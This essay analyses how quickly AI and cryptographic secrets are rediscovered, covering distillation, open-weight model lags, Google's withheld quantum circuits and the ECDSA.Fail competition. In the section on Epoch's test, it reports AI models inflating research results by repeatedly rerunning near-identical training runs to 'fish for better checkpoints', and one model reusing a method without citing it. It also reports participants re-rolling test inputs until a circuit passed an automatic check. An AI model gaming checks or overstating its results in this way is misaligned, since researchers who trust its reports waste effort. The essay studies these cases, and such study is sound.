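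Companies have distilled rivals' models on a large scale. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, cites an Anthropic report that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Epoch thinks distillation might reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and that the follower would still have to do its own reinforcement learning.

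Toner thinks it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies follow American ones so quickly. She considers their own innovations and other ways of acquiring secrets at least as important. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. If a rival matches a model four months after its release, its speed may come partly from its own research, partly from training on the model's answers and partly from a former employee, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

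When a rival matches a model that few people can use, the restricted access partly rules out distillation (training on the model's answers) as the explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that within about five months the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) with strong abilities of the same kind. Zhipu can hardly have trained on millions of Mythos Preview's answers, but it could have trained on answers from GPT-5.5, another model with greatly improved hacking skills, which OpenAI had put on general sale that same April.

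### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the data on how far behind followers are comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI measured the lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

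Epoch AI's rule is lenient, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 index points suggests a similar lag of about seven months, because Epoch AI separately estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview.

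Lags also depend on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had matched the level in hacking and related skills that closed models reached six to seven months earlier. A few months before, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had put the gap for the earlier GLM-5.2 at four months on 70 short tasks and just under seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

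| Measure | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 2026 | About 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 2026 | About 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that scores on public questions overstate the abilities of open models. Developers can train on published questions, or on very similar ones, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. The lag measured on private questions is probably closer to the lag in ordinary use, although errors by the outside companies that host open models for these tests may exaggerate it.

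### Why release dates misstate the lag

All these measurements compare the dates on which companies released models, and companies can have a capability long before they release it. Suppose that the leader waits a months between reaching a capability and releasing it, and the follower waits b months. Then

lag between releases = true lag + b − a

If the leader waits six months to release a model and the follower waits one, a four-month lag between releases means the follower was nine months behind. Release dates can also overstate the lag. DeepMind waited a year to announce Gopher, so the model appeared to be 18 months behind GPT-3 instead of about seven. Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that closed companies may have reached his benchmark scores earlier with private models, and Epoch adds that these companies do not always release their best models.

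The lag between rival models also includes the follower's training time. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If the lag was four months, the follower could therefore have rediscovered the method within a month of the leader's release, or before it.

The lag also grows between releases, even when no company's research slows down. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind. The lag can be measured only for scores that open models have already matched. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index, against 337 for Kimi, and no one will know how long that lead lasted until an open model reaches 368.

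A leading developer's fastest rival may be another leader rather than an open-weight developer. In April 2026, AISI observed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If either company used a secret method to make its jump, the other matched the result almost immediately, whether or not by the same means.

### How much do private methods contribute?

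Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate private methods from the other causes of good performance. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used each model's score y on a test of general knowledge and reasoning to fit the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(computing) + period + company + remainder

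The period term measures progress that all developers share, the company term measures a particular developer's advantage, and the remainder covers everything specific to one model. Ten times as much computing raises a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

Mertens and colleagues found that which company built a model explained 14 to 18 per cent of the differences between models. The company mattered a lot among small models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others. It mattered much less at the frontier, where scale accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing power.

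However, the company term is a poor measure of secrecy. It includes good engineering, better data and the use of another model as a teacher, so a company that trains its model on a rival's outputs can appear to have a secret method. If several leading companies independently find the same unpublished method, the equation treats it as shared progress. The equation also assumes that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and the equation would attribute that growth to computing power.

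The computing estimates are also uncertain. Mertens and colleagues say that computing for the top models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI puts Llama 2 70B at 8.1 × 10²³ operations, which would imply about 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch's speculative figure for Grok 4, a very large model that xAI released later. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too high, the calculation overstates the effect of scale, though scale would probably still be the largest factor.

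Epoch's data also contain a counterexample. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on the general index with an estimated 86 times less computing. Something other than scale made up the difference, possibly Moonshot's own methods, published research or distillation. Grok 4 was also probably inefficient for its size.

### Are algorithmic secrets decisive?

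Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that poor protection of algorithmic secrets was the most likely way for China to stay competitive in advanced AI. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reason that such secrets should be protected because a stolen model is useful only until a better one replaces it, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model its new owner builds. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much easier to use. Someone who obtained it before publication could have improved each later generation of models, provided they had the computing power and staff to apply it.

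People who expect fast rediscovery can point to the many companies that had reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI takes a middle position. It thinks ideas spread quickly between companies, but in both directions, since the leaders also read their followers' papers and hire their researchers. It therefore doesn't expect this spread to help followers enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing. Epoch also observes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. They would need fewer experiments if they could easily learn their rivals' methods.

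How long a typical secret lasts makes a great difference to this dispute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have roughly tripled the value of a given amount of computing each year. At that rate a lead of t years in algorithms is worth

3ᵗ

times as much computing. A four-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.4, and a two-year lead a factor of 9. Secrets that last for months are useful to a company but could not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, while secrets that last for two years nearly could.

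Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that it can take anywhere from weeks to years for somebody else to find an insight, but they don't estimate how many insights fall at each end of that range. One property they use to classify insights, how easily outsiders can notice them, should help predict the time. Outsiders can notice some methods by watching a product, and the paper gives reasoning models as an example that is easy to spot and work out. A small improvement to training may leave no visible trace. The well-known cases of fast matching nearly all involve products whose makers advertised what was new about them, so they are a poor guide to how quickly rivals match methods that outsiders can't see.

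A company can keep its lead even if rivals rediscover its methods quickly. Suppose that it finds 20 small improvements a year, each of which raises efficiency by 10 per cent, and that rivals take six months on average to find each one. At any time the company has about 20 × 0.5 = 10 improvements that its rivals lack, which together make it 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as efficient as it would be without them. No secret lasts long, but the company keeps finding new ones. If rivals stole all ten, the company would lose its lead at once and need months to rebuild it. The lead would be smaller if the rivals had secrets of their own.

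Anthropic's recent behaviour suggests that it believes some of its knowledge is still exclusive. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and could help competitors advance faster. Anthropic would gain little by hiding this information if it expected its rivals to have it already, but it may be wrong about what they know, and it loses little by being cautious.

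METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, so rivals can read those without seeing most of the evidence behind them. The case could eventually help measure how long AI secrets last, because METR knows what Anthropic withheld in November 2026 and could record when, if ever, each item first appears elsewhere.

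## Do AI research tools shorten the time to rediscovery?

AI research tools can shorten the time to rediscovery, but the best evidence so far comes from a problem with a clear target, an easy automatic check and a key idea that was already in print. The problem was to match or beat quantum circuits that Google withheld in March 2026. A human specialist matched them in about two months, and people working with AI agents produced much better ones in the next two. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method without having seen the published one, the models made little progress.

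### The circuits that Google withheld

Elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography, protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do but ordinary computers cannot feasibly reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse it using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built such a machine, so researchers estimate how big it would have to be by designing the quantum circuit, the full list of operations it would carry out. The main requirements are logical qubits, error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

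Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that in about mid-2025 he found a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography with a tenth of the computing resources. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections. Google announced the result on 31 March 2026 without publishing the circuits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) reports that one circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates.

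Google supported these figures with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and outputs 5. The proof shows that the program ran and produced 5, but not whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

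Google's private input was a circuit, and its public program tested that circuit:

1. Google published a hash of the circuit, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered it.
2. The program used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so that Google could not simply choose easy ones.
3. The program ran the circuit on each input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates.
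4. Cryptographic software produced a proof that the program had finished without finding an error and that the counts were within the stated limits.

The circuit carries out only one step of the attack, called point addition. A full attack repeats this step 28 times and does little else, so the cost of the step largely determines the total. If a circuit gave wrong answers for 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be

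0.99^9,024 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰

However, the proof's reliability depended on the program's. Two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's code to produce a valid proof for a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific results.

### A match in two months

On 1 June, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on being the first to match the circuits. Schrottenloher published the full design and the code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. According to the website PostQuantum, a full attack with his faster version would take about 58 million Toffoli gates, compared with 64 million for Google's equivalent (the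 70 million that Google announced was an upper limit). The two sets of circuits are interchangeable in use.

Schrottenloher's work was only partly independent. He never saw Google's circuits, but Google's paper showed him what was achievable and described the overall structure of the attack, which he also used. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof itself revealed two facts about their general approach, although they thought neither would surprise a specialist.

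The key technique was also already in print. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) had introduced it for a different quantum algorithm, and four of that paper's eight authors also worked on the withheld circuits. Multiplication takes up a large share of the computing resources in both algorithms, so a way to do it with fewer qubits helps both. Schrottenloher credits the earlier paper with his main idea, though he worked out his own version and added optimisations he believes are new. He therefore had a strong hint when he rediscovered the finished circuits, because the first discoverers had published the idea themselves.

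Gidney says that he and his colleagues knew this could happen. He compares secrets to lies, because keeping one requires keeping others. Circuits for different purposes share basic parts, so protecting this one would have required Google to withhold its work on other algorithms too.

Gidney made his improvement about a year before Schrottenloher matched it, and the key technique was public for more than seven months of that year. Schrottenloher matched it only after Google's announcement and presents his work as an open counterpart to Google's, so the announcement clearly influenced him. But others were already looking for similar savings. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint by Han Luo and colleagues with a different way to save qubits in the most resource-intensive part of the calculation. It appeared only days after Google's announcement, probably too soon to be a response.

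AI does not seem to explain how quickly Schrottenloher succeeded. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) lists his design among those that individual specialists or small teams produced through manual design and heuristic search.

### Why Google tried secrecy and Gidney gave it up

Google wanted to warn people about the threat without helping attackers. Gidney thought a quantum computer able to break this cryptography was unlikely to exist within a few years, but he put the chance above 10 per cent. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their vulnerable systems in time. Babbush and colleagues compared their decision to a software embargo. Embargoes usually last a few months, but security researchers often allow more time for flaws that are hard to fix. Replacing the cryptography in a currency such as Bitcoin could take years.

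Complete silence was risky too, because cryptocurrency users who overestimated how large a quantum computer an attacker would need might put off the change. Publishing figures without evidence could also do harm, since an unfounded alarm could damage the public confidence on which a currency's value partly depends. The proof let Google publish credible figures while withholding the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other research teams to do the same.

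Schrottenloher chose to make his result fully reproducible, as earlier researchers in the field had done, and said a full discussion of Google's arguments was beyond his paper's scope. Joliot's group had similarly undone Szilard's plan for secrecy by publishing in 1939.

Some specialists had expected Google's secret to be short-lived. Two days after the announcement, in the forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (Simon, 2026), Jeffrey Burdges wrote that a well-resourced attacker could always hire people who would eventually reproduce such a result. Gidney had not expected the secret to last until the end of the year, and after Schrottenloher's paper appeared, he concluded that researchers should publish openly and gave three reasons.

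His first reason was that announcing a secret attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. This number is N in the hazard rate. If the existing specialists would have taken 20 years on average, a hundred times as many equally capable people would take about ten weeks. Most newcomers would be less capable, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could still be very large.

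Gidney also argued that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. His example was George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, he argued that a zero-knowledge proof shows criminals or hostile governments whom to threaten for the secret. That would be a leak rather than a rediscovery, but the proof would have caused it.

Gidney considered the benefits of the proofs negligible. Google had set a 2029 target for its move to quantum-resistant cryptography, so two months made little difference to anyone with a similar deadline. The circuits might have stayed secret longer if the technique had not been published and Google had said nothing, but then the public would have had no warning.

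### What AI agents added

ECDSA.Fail, a public competition to design better circuits for the same step of the attack, began on 30 May 2026, just before Schrottenloher's paper appeared. Over about eight weeks, more than 100 participants, most of them working with AI agents, made more than 400 accepted improvements. The agents proposed changes to a circuit. A program modelled on Google's test then checked whether the circuit still worked and scored it by multiplying the number of qubits by the average number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. Everyone could see the accepted circuits and build on them.

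By 26 July the participants had cut the score by 86.1 per cent, to about half of Google's reported figure.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the competition | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google's circuit with fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Best entry on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
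| The same entry, adapted for use in a full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |
| Best score after 26 July | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

The 86 per cent exaggerates the advance on existing knowledge, because the competition started from an inefficient circuit; Google's already scored 72 per cent lower. The competition also gave each circuit one of its two inputs as ordinary data, whereas the most efficient form of the full attack needs both in quantum form. When Long and colleagues adapted the best entry to meet this requirement, its advantage over Google's circuit fell from a half to about a third. Because of this and other differences in how the circuits' resource use and errors were counted, they do not claim that their circuits are strictly better than Google's.

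The test also allowed a form of luck. As in Google's proof, the test inputs depended on the circuit, so participants could make a meaningless change to their circuit, get a new set of inputs, and repeat this until the circuit passed. On 100,000 separate inputs, the best entry failed 0.192 per cent of the time. A circuit with that failure rate has a chance of

(1 − 0.00192)^9,024 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

of passing all the official tests, or about one in 34 million, so its designers presumably tried a great many versions. This did not make the circuit useless, because Shor's algorithm can tolerate occasional errors. But it shows how a search can exploit the details of an automatic check.

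The competition's records contain no sign that the agents found the key idea for themselves, which matters more to anyone trying to keep a secret. Khattar and colleagues' paper had been public for months, but entries that used the technique appeared only after Schrottenloher had shown how to apply it to this problem. The agents then quickly used and improved it. Long and colleagues point out that the competition had been open for only a few days by then, with few participants and no sophisticated tools for searching the literature. The agents' failure to make the connection is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't have.

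People also made many of the important decisions. They chose which designs to pursue, noticed when a search had stalled and sometimes told agents to accept a temporarily worse circuit to rebuild part of it. New participants with different models, tools or expertise repeatedly made further improvements after progress seemed to have stopped. The competition is strong evidence that people with AI agents can improve a published design very quickly. It does not measure independent rediscovery, because the participants read Schrottenloher's paper and one another's entries.

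### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can repeat a discovery without access to the original. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new method for training a language model. The method had to improve performance as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but it didn't have to be SDPO itself. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

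On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and its share fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared scores after similar training times. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation between them. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points higher than a typical one. A research team that trusted such reports could waste a lot of time on methods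 that do nothing.

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had more recent training data and showed signs of having memorised details of SDPO, but neither matched the original paper's result. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the technique, without citing its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. A company that learned the outline of a rival's secret method might therefore still need skilled people to make it work.

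This is early evidence from a single training method, which researchers chose because it had succeeded. Many of AI companies' secrets are smaller improvements, which may be easier to find. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast, with current models scoring far better than models would have a year earlier. The results show what two models could do in 2026 with a limited budget, and an AI company could give its own models much more time and computing power.

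### Does automatic checking make the difference?

How much AI speeds up rediscovery seems to depend more on the quality of the check than on whether a computer can check the answer at all. Duplicate vulnerability reports have surged, and a researcher can often confirm a bug by making the program crash. But Epoch's models also had a numerical score to improve, so the existence of a check alone doesn't explain the surge. A program can count the gates in a circuit exactly and test the circuit with little computation, so a small improvement is easy to recognise. Evaluating a training method takes experiments that need a lot of computation, and their results vary by chance.

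The two cases also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of checking. In ECDSA.Fail, more than 100 people guided agents for eight weeks, shared their results and could read a paper that contained the key idea. In Epoch's test, each model worked alone without that idea. A fairer comparison would give agents the circuit-checking program but no access to Schrottenloher's paper or the one before it.

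An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect suggests that a measurable goal is not enough to produce new ideas. Its agents tried to improve a score step by step. The company had removed their internet access, partly because it suspected that earlier agents had relied too heavily on existing work. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled published ones.

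The evidence fits a model in which the time to rediscovery has two parts, the time until someone has the right idea and the time needed to make it work. Suppose the idea takes five years on average and the work takes one. If AI makes the work ten times as fast but does not help with the idea, the total falls only from 6 years to 5.1. But if a hint supplies the idea, only the work remains, and AI shortens that from a year to about five weeks. AI of this kind would do little to shorten the life of a well-kept secret, but it would make every hint much more damaging.

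The balance would change if AI became better at finding the idea. A system able to read the whole literature might be expected to make the connection that Schrottenloher made between a technique in one paper and a problem in another. Long and colleagues say developers should strengthen this ability. The benefit would be smaller if most searchers used similar models, because those models might all miss the same connection.

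### Tests with a cut-off date

Epoch's experiment worked because the models' training data ended before the SDPO paper could have entered it. The same approach could measure rediscovery more generally. Researchers would choose a discovery and a model trained only on older text, then test whether the model can make the discovery from what was known at the time. The history of science can't be rerun, but researchers can run a model many times and count its failures as well as its successes. Historical lists of multiple discoveries don't include those failures.

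If a model fails to make a discovery in 20 attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the discovery would not stay secret for long if hundreds of rivals were running the same model.

A test of this kind also stops working once newer models have been trained on the answer. Epoch's researchers could tell that GPT-6 Astra had already been exposed to SDPO because it searched for the name in the code they had given it. Prior exposure would be harder to detect in a model that had learned the idea without the name, and that model's success would look like independent rediscovery.

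Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, has proposed a much more demanding version. He would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Repeated success would be good evidence that the theory was ripe for discovery by 1911, a question that historical argument has not settled. It would not show how soon another physicist would have found the theory, because a model can draw on far more of the literature than one person could read.

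A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might be too weak. Much less text survives from before 1911 than modern models normally train on. The question could also make success too easy, since whoever writes it knows the answer. Asking the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, for example, would already tell it which problem to solve. To show how long a secret would last without hints, a test would have to let the model choose the problem itself.

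## When does rediscovery turn prevention into delay?

Withholding a discovery prevents harm only if the secret lasts as long as the knowledge would be dangerous. Otherwise it delays the harm, which may still be worthwhile. How long the secret lasts depends mostly on what other researchers do, so one person who stays silent has much less control over that than a field that agrees to stop looking.

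### Will people discover everything eventually?

If every possible discovery will eventually be made, no secret can be permanent. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) proposed a similar idea, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. On this view, neglecting one line of research would make little difference in the long run, because people would either get the same capability by an indirect route or gain instruments and understanding good enough for even a tiny effort on the direct route to succeed.

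Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might continue doing research and still never develop a capability that they could have developed. He also left open when discoveries would come, in what order, and whether anyone would use them. A secret could therefore last 500 years, longer than almost any danger its holder could plan for, and still be consistent with the conjecture.

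The condition that work does not effectively cease is also more demanding than it looks, because research in general can continue while interest in one question fades. Suppose that the hazard of rediscovery starts at 0.1 a year and halves every ten years as people move on to other subjects. Added up over all future time, the hazard comes to

0.1 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

and the chance that nobody ever makes the discovery is e^(−1.44), or about 24 per cent, although the search never quite stops. For Bostrom to be right about such a discovery, general progress must make it easier faster than people lose interest in it.

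Competition is one reason to expect people to keep looking. Before joining Google DeepMind, Allan Dafoe studied technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that technology merely opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". When one group gains an advantage by using a new technology, other groups must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

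Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the skill. This lasted for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and Japan soon set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice could last only as long as Western powers allowed. But because it lasted so long, a shogun who wanted to keep guns out of Japan during his own lifetime succeeded.

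### Technologies that people left alone

Critics of inevitability point to technologies that looked feasible and useful but were abandoned or never pursued. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, describes dozens in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, although he says many need much more analysis. He suspects there are many others, since a technology that nobody builds leaves few records.

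Some of these cases are weaker than they look. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as plausible a reason. When a government cancels a weapon, the knowledge of how to build it remains. Most of the cases show that people can refrain from using knowledge, which is easier than keeping everyone from acquiring it.

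Even a very large benefit does not guarantee that anyone will do the work of developing a discovery. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. People had noticed similar effects many times over thousands of years and done little with them.

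Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is a case where researchers discouraged one another. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the potential benefits at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. According to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the idea dates from 1974 and remained taboo among scientists until 2006. The editor of a major climate journal then broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold. Such a sudden rise suggests that many researchers could have worked on the subject earlier but held back, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. The financial incentive may have been smaller than the total benefit implies, because it is unclear who could have profited.

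### One silent holder or a whole field

GCHQ's silence about public-key cryptography did not stop American academics from working on it, whereas the taboo on geoengineering kept researchers from starting. In the model of rediscovery, N searchers each have a hazard h of finding the answer. Secrecy forces them to find it themselves, but it changes neither N nor h, except perhaps by depriving them of a useful component. A norm or law that discourages people from searching lowers N, and one that denies them equipment or computing power lowers h.

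Suppose that 20 groups are looking for a result that somebody has already found and kept secret, and each has a hazard of 0.05 a year of finding it. The secret's half-life is about eight months. If a restriction leads 18 of the groups to stop, the half-life rises tenfold, to about seven years, so a restriction can be useful even if some groups ignore it. Grace criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all, and a regulation that would miss some projects as worthless.

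The gain would be smaller if the two remaining groups were the most capable, or if they worked harder because they had less competition. If each group's hazard tripled, the half-life would be only 2.3 years.

Restraint is also more fragile for knowledge than for physical products, because a single group that publishes a discovery gives it to everyone, while a country that builds one forbidden power station adds only the risk of that station. In June 1940, British and German physicists could learn from one Berkeley paper much of what Louis Turner had agreed to withhold about plutonium. Scientists who want to keep something unknown therefore have to keep discouraging both research and publication. If the restraint ends while the knowledge is still dangerous, the hazard can quickly return to its old level.

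Maas thinks restraint would be harder for AI than for many of the technologies on his list. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he says restraint was easier when development took a long time and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. These conditions seem weaker or absent in AI. AI Impacts adds that enforcement is a problem, because a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction.

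### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Withholding a dangerous result can prevent a lot of damage even if another group will soon publish the same thing. If other groups would publish at a constant hazard of 2 a year, publishing now brings the date forward by six months on average. If misuse costs $10 million a month, the decision to publish costs about $60 million. The decision matters less when other groups are closer to publishing, because withholding then delays misuse for less time.

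Expecting others to publish a result can also lead to publication that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose ten groups have the same result and each expects the others to publish. All ten may then publish, even if each would have kept the result secret had it expected the others to do so. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore think researchers should leave other groups' likely publications out of the decision and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

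The field-wide question is the right one for a journal, a conference or anyone else who sets a rule for many people. It is less relevant to a lone researcher who knows that a rival's paper will come out next week, because withholding would then protect almost nobody and the researcher would lose the benefits of publishing. It becomes more relevant to an individual when other researchers are likely to follow their example.

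Shevlane and Dafoe account for the chance that attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers. Publication adds less harm in those cases, but how much it adds depends on the attacker. The people who gain most from publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An intelligence agency may be above this zone, and someone who cannot understand the publication is below it. Within a publication, the main idea is most useful to experts who had nearly found it, while computer code helps less skilled people and a trained AI model helps those who cannot afford to train one.

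The two Brown University graduates who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, and that withholding the model was therefore pointless. But they had expertise and a computing budget that many people lack, and once they released their copy, people with neither could use it. Their success is weak evidence that most people who might misuse the model could have built it themselves.

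For the same reason, the first rediscovery may not be the one that matters. If a foreign government discovers a secret and doesn't reveal it, criminals still don't have it. The quantum-circuit competition suggests that AI agents are generally better at applying a published technique than at finding one. If so, they may have widened the Goldilocks zone since 2020.

### Will the secret outlast the need for it?

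A practical test is to compare the expected time to rediscovery with the time needed to prepare a defence. If the hazard is constant and the secret has a half-life of H, its chance of lasting through a preparation time of T is

2^(−T/H)

A secret with a half-life of six months has a 71 per cent chance of lasting three months and a 6 per cent chance of lasting two years.

| Half-life of the secret | Defence takes 3 months | Defence takes 2 years | Defence takes 10 years |
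|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 6% | About one in a million |
| 5 years | 97% | 76% | 25% |
| 50 years | Over 99% | 97% | 87% |

If a secret's half-life equals the time needed to prepare a defence, the secret has only an even chance of lasting until the defence is ready. For a 90 per cent chance, the half-life must be about 6.6 times the preparation time. A secret with a shorter half-life can still be useful. With a half-life of six months and a defence that takes two years, secrecy covers about eight of the 24 months on average.

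The preparation time varies widely. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Physical locks are much slower to change. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Some threats have no good defence. Knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter, so publishing the details in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan attack each other much more than protect themselves. In such a case, one holder's silence can only delay the danger, unless a treaty or other political change removes it before others rediscover the knowledge.

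Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much of the misuse of AI is also hard to defend against because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People have good reasons to rely on familiar voices, and a software update cannot change that habit.

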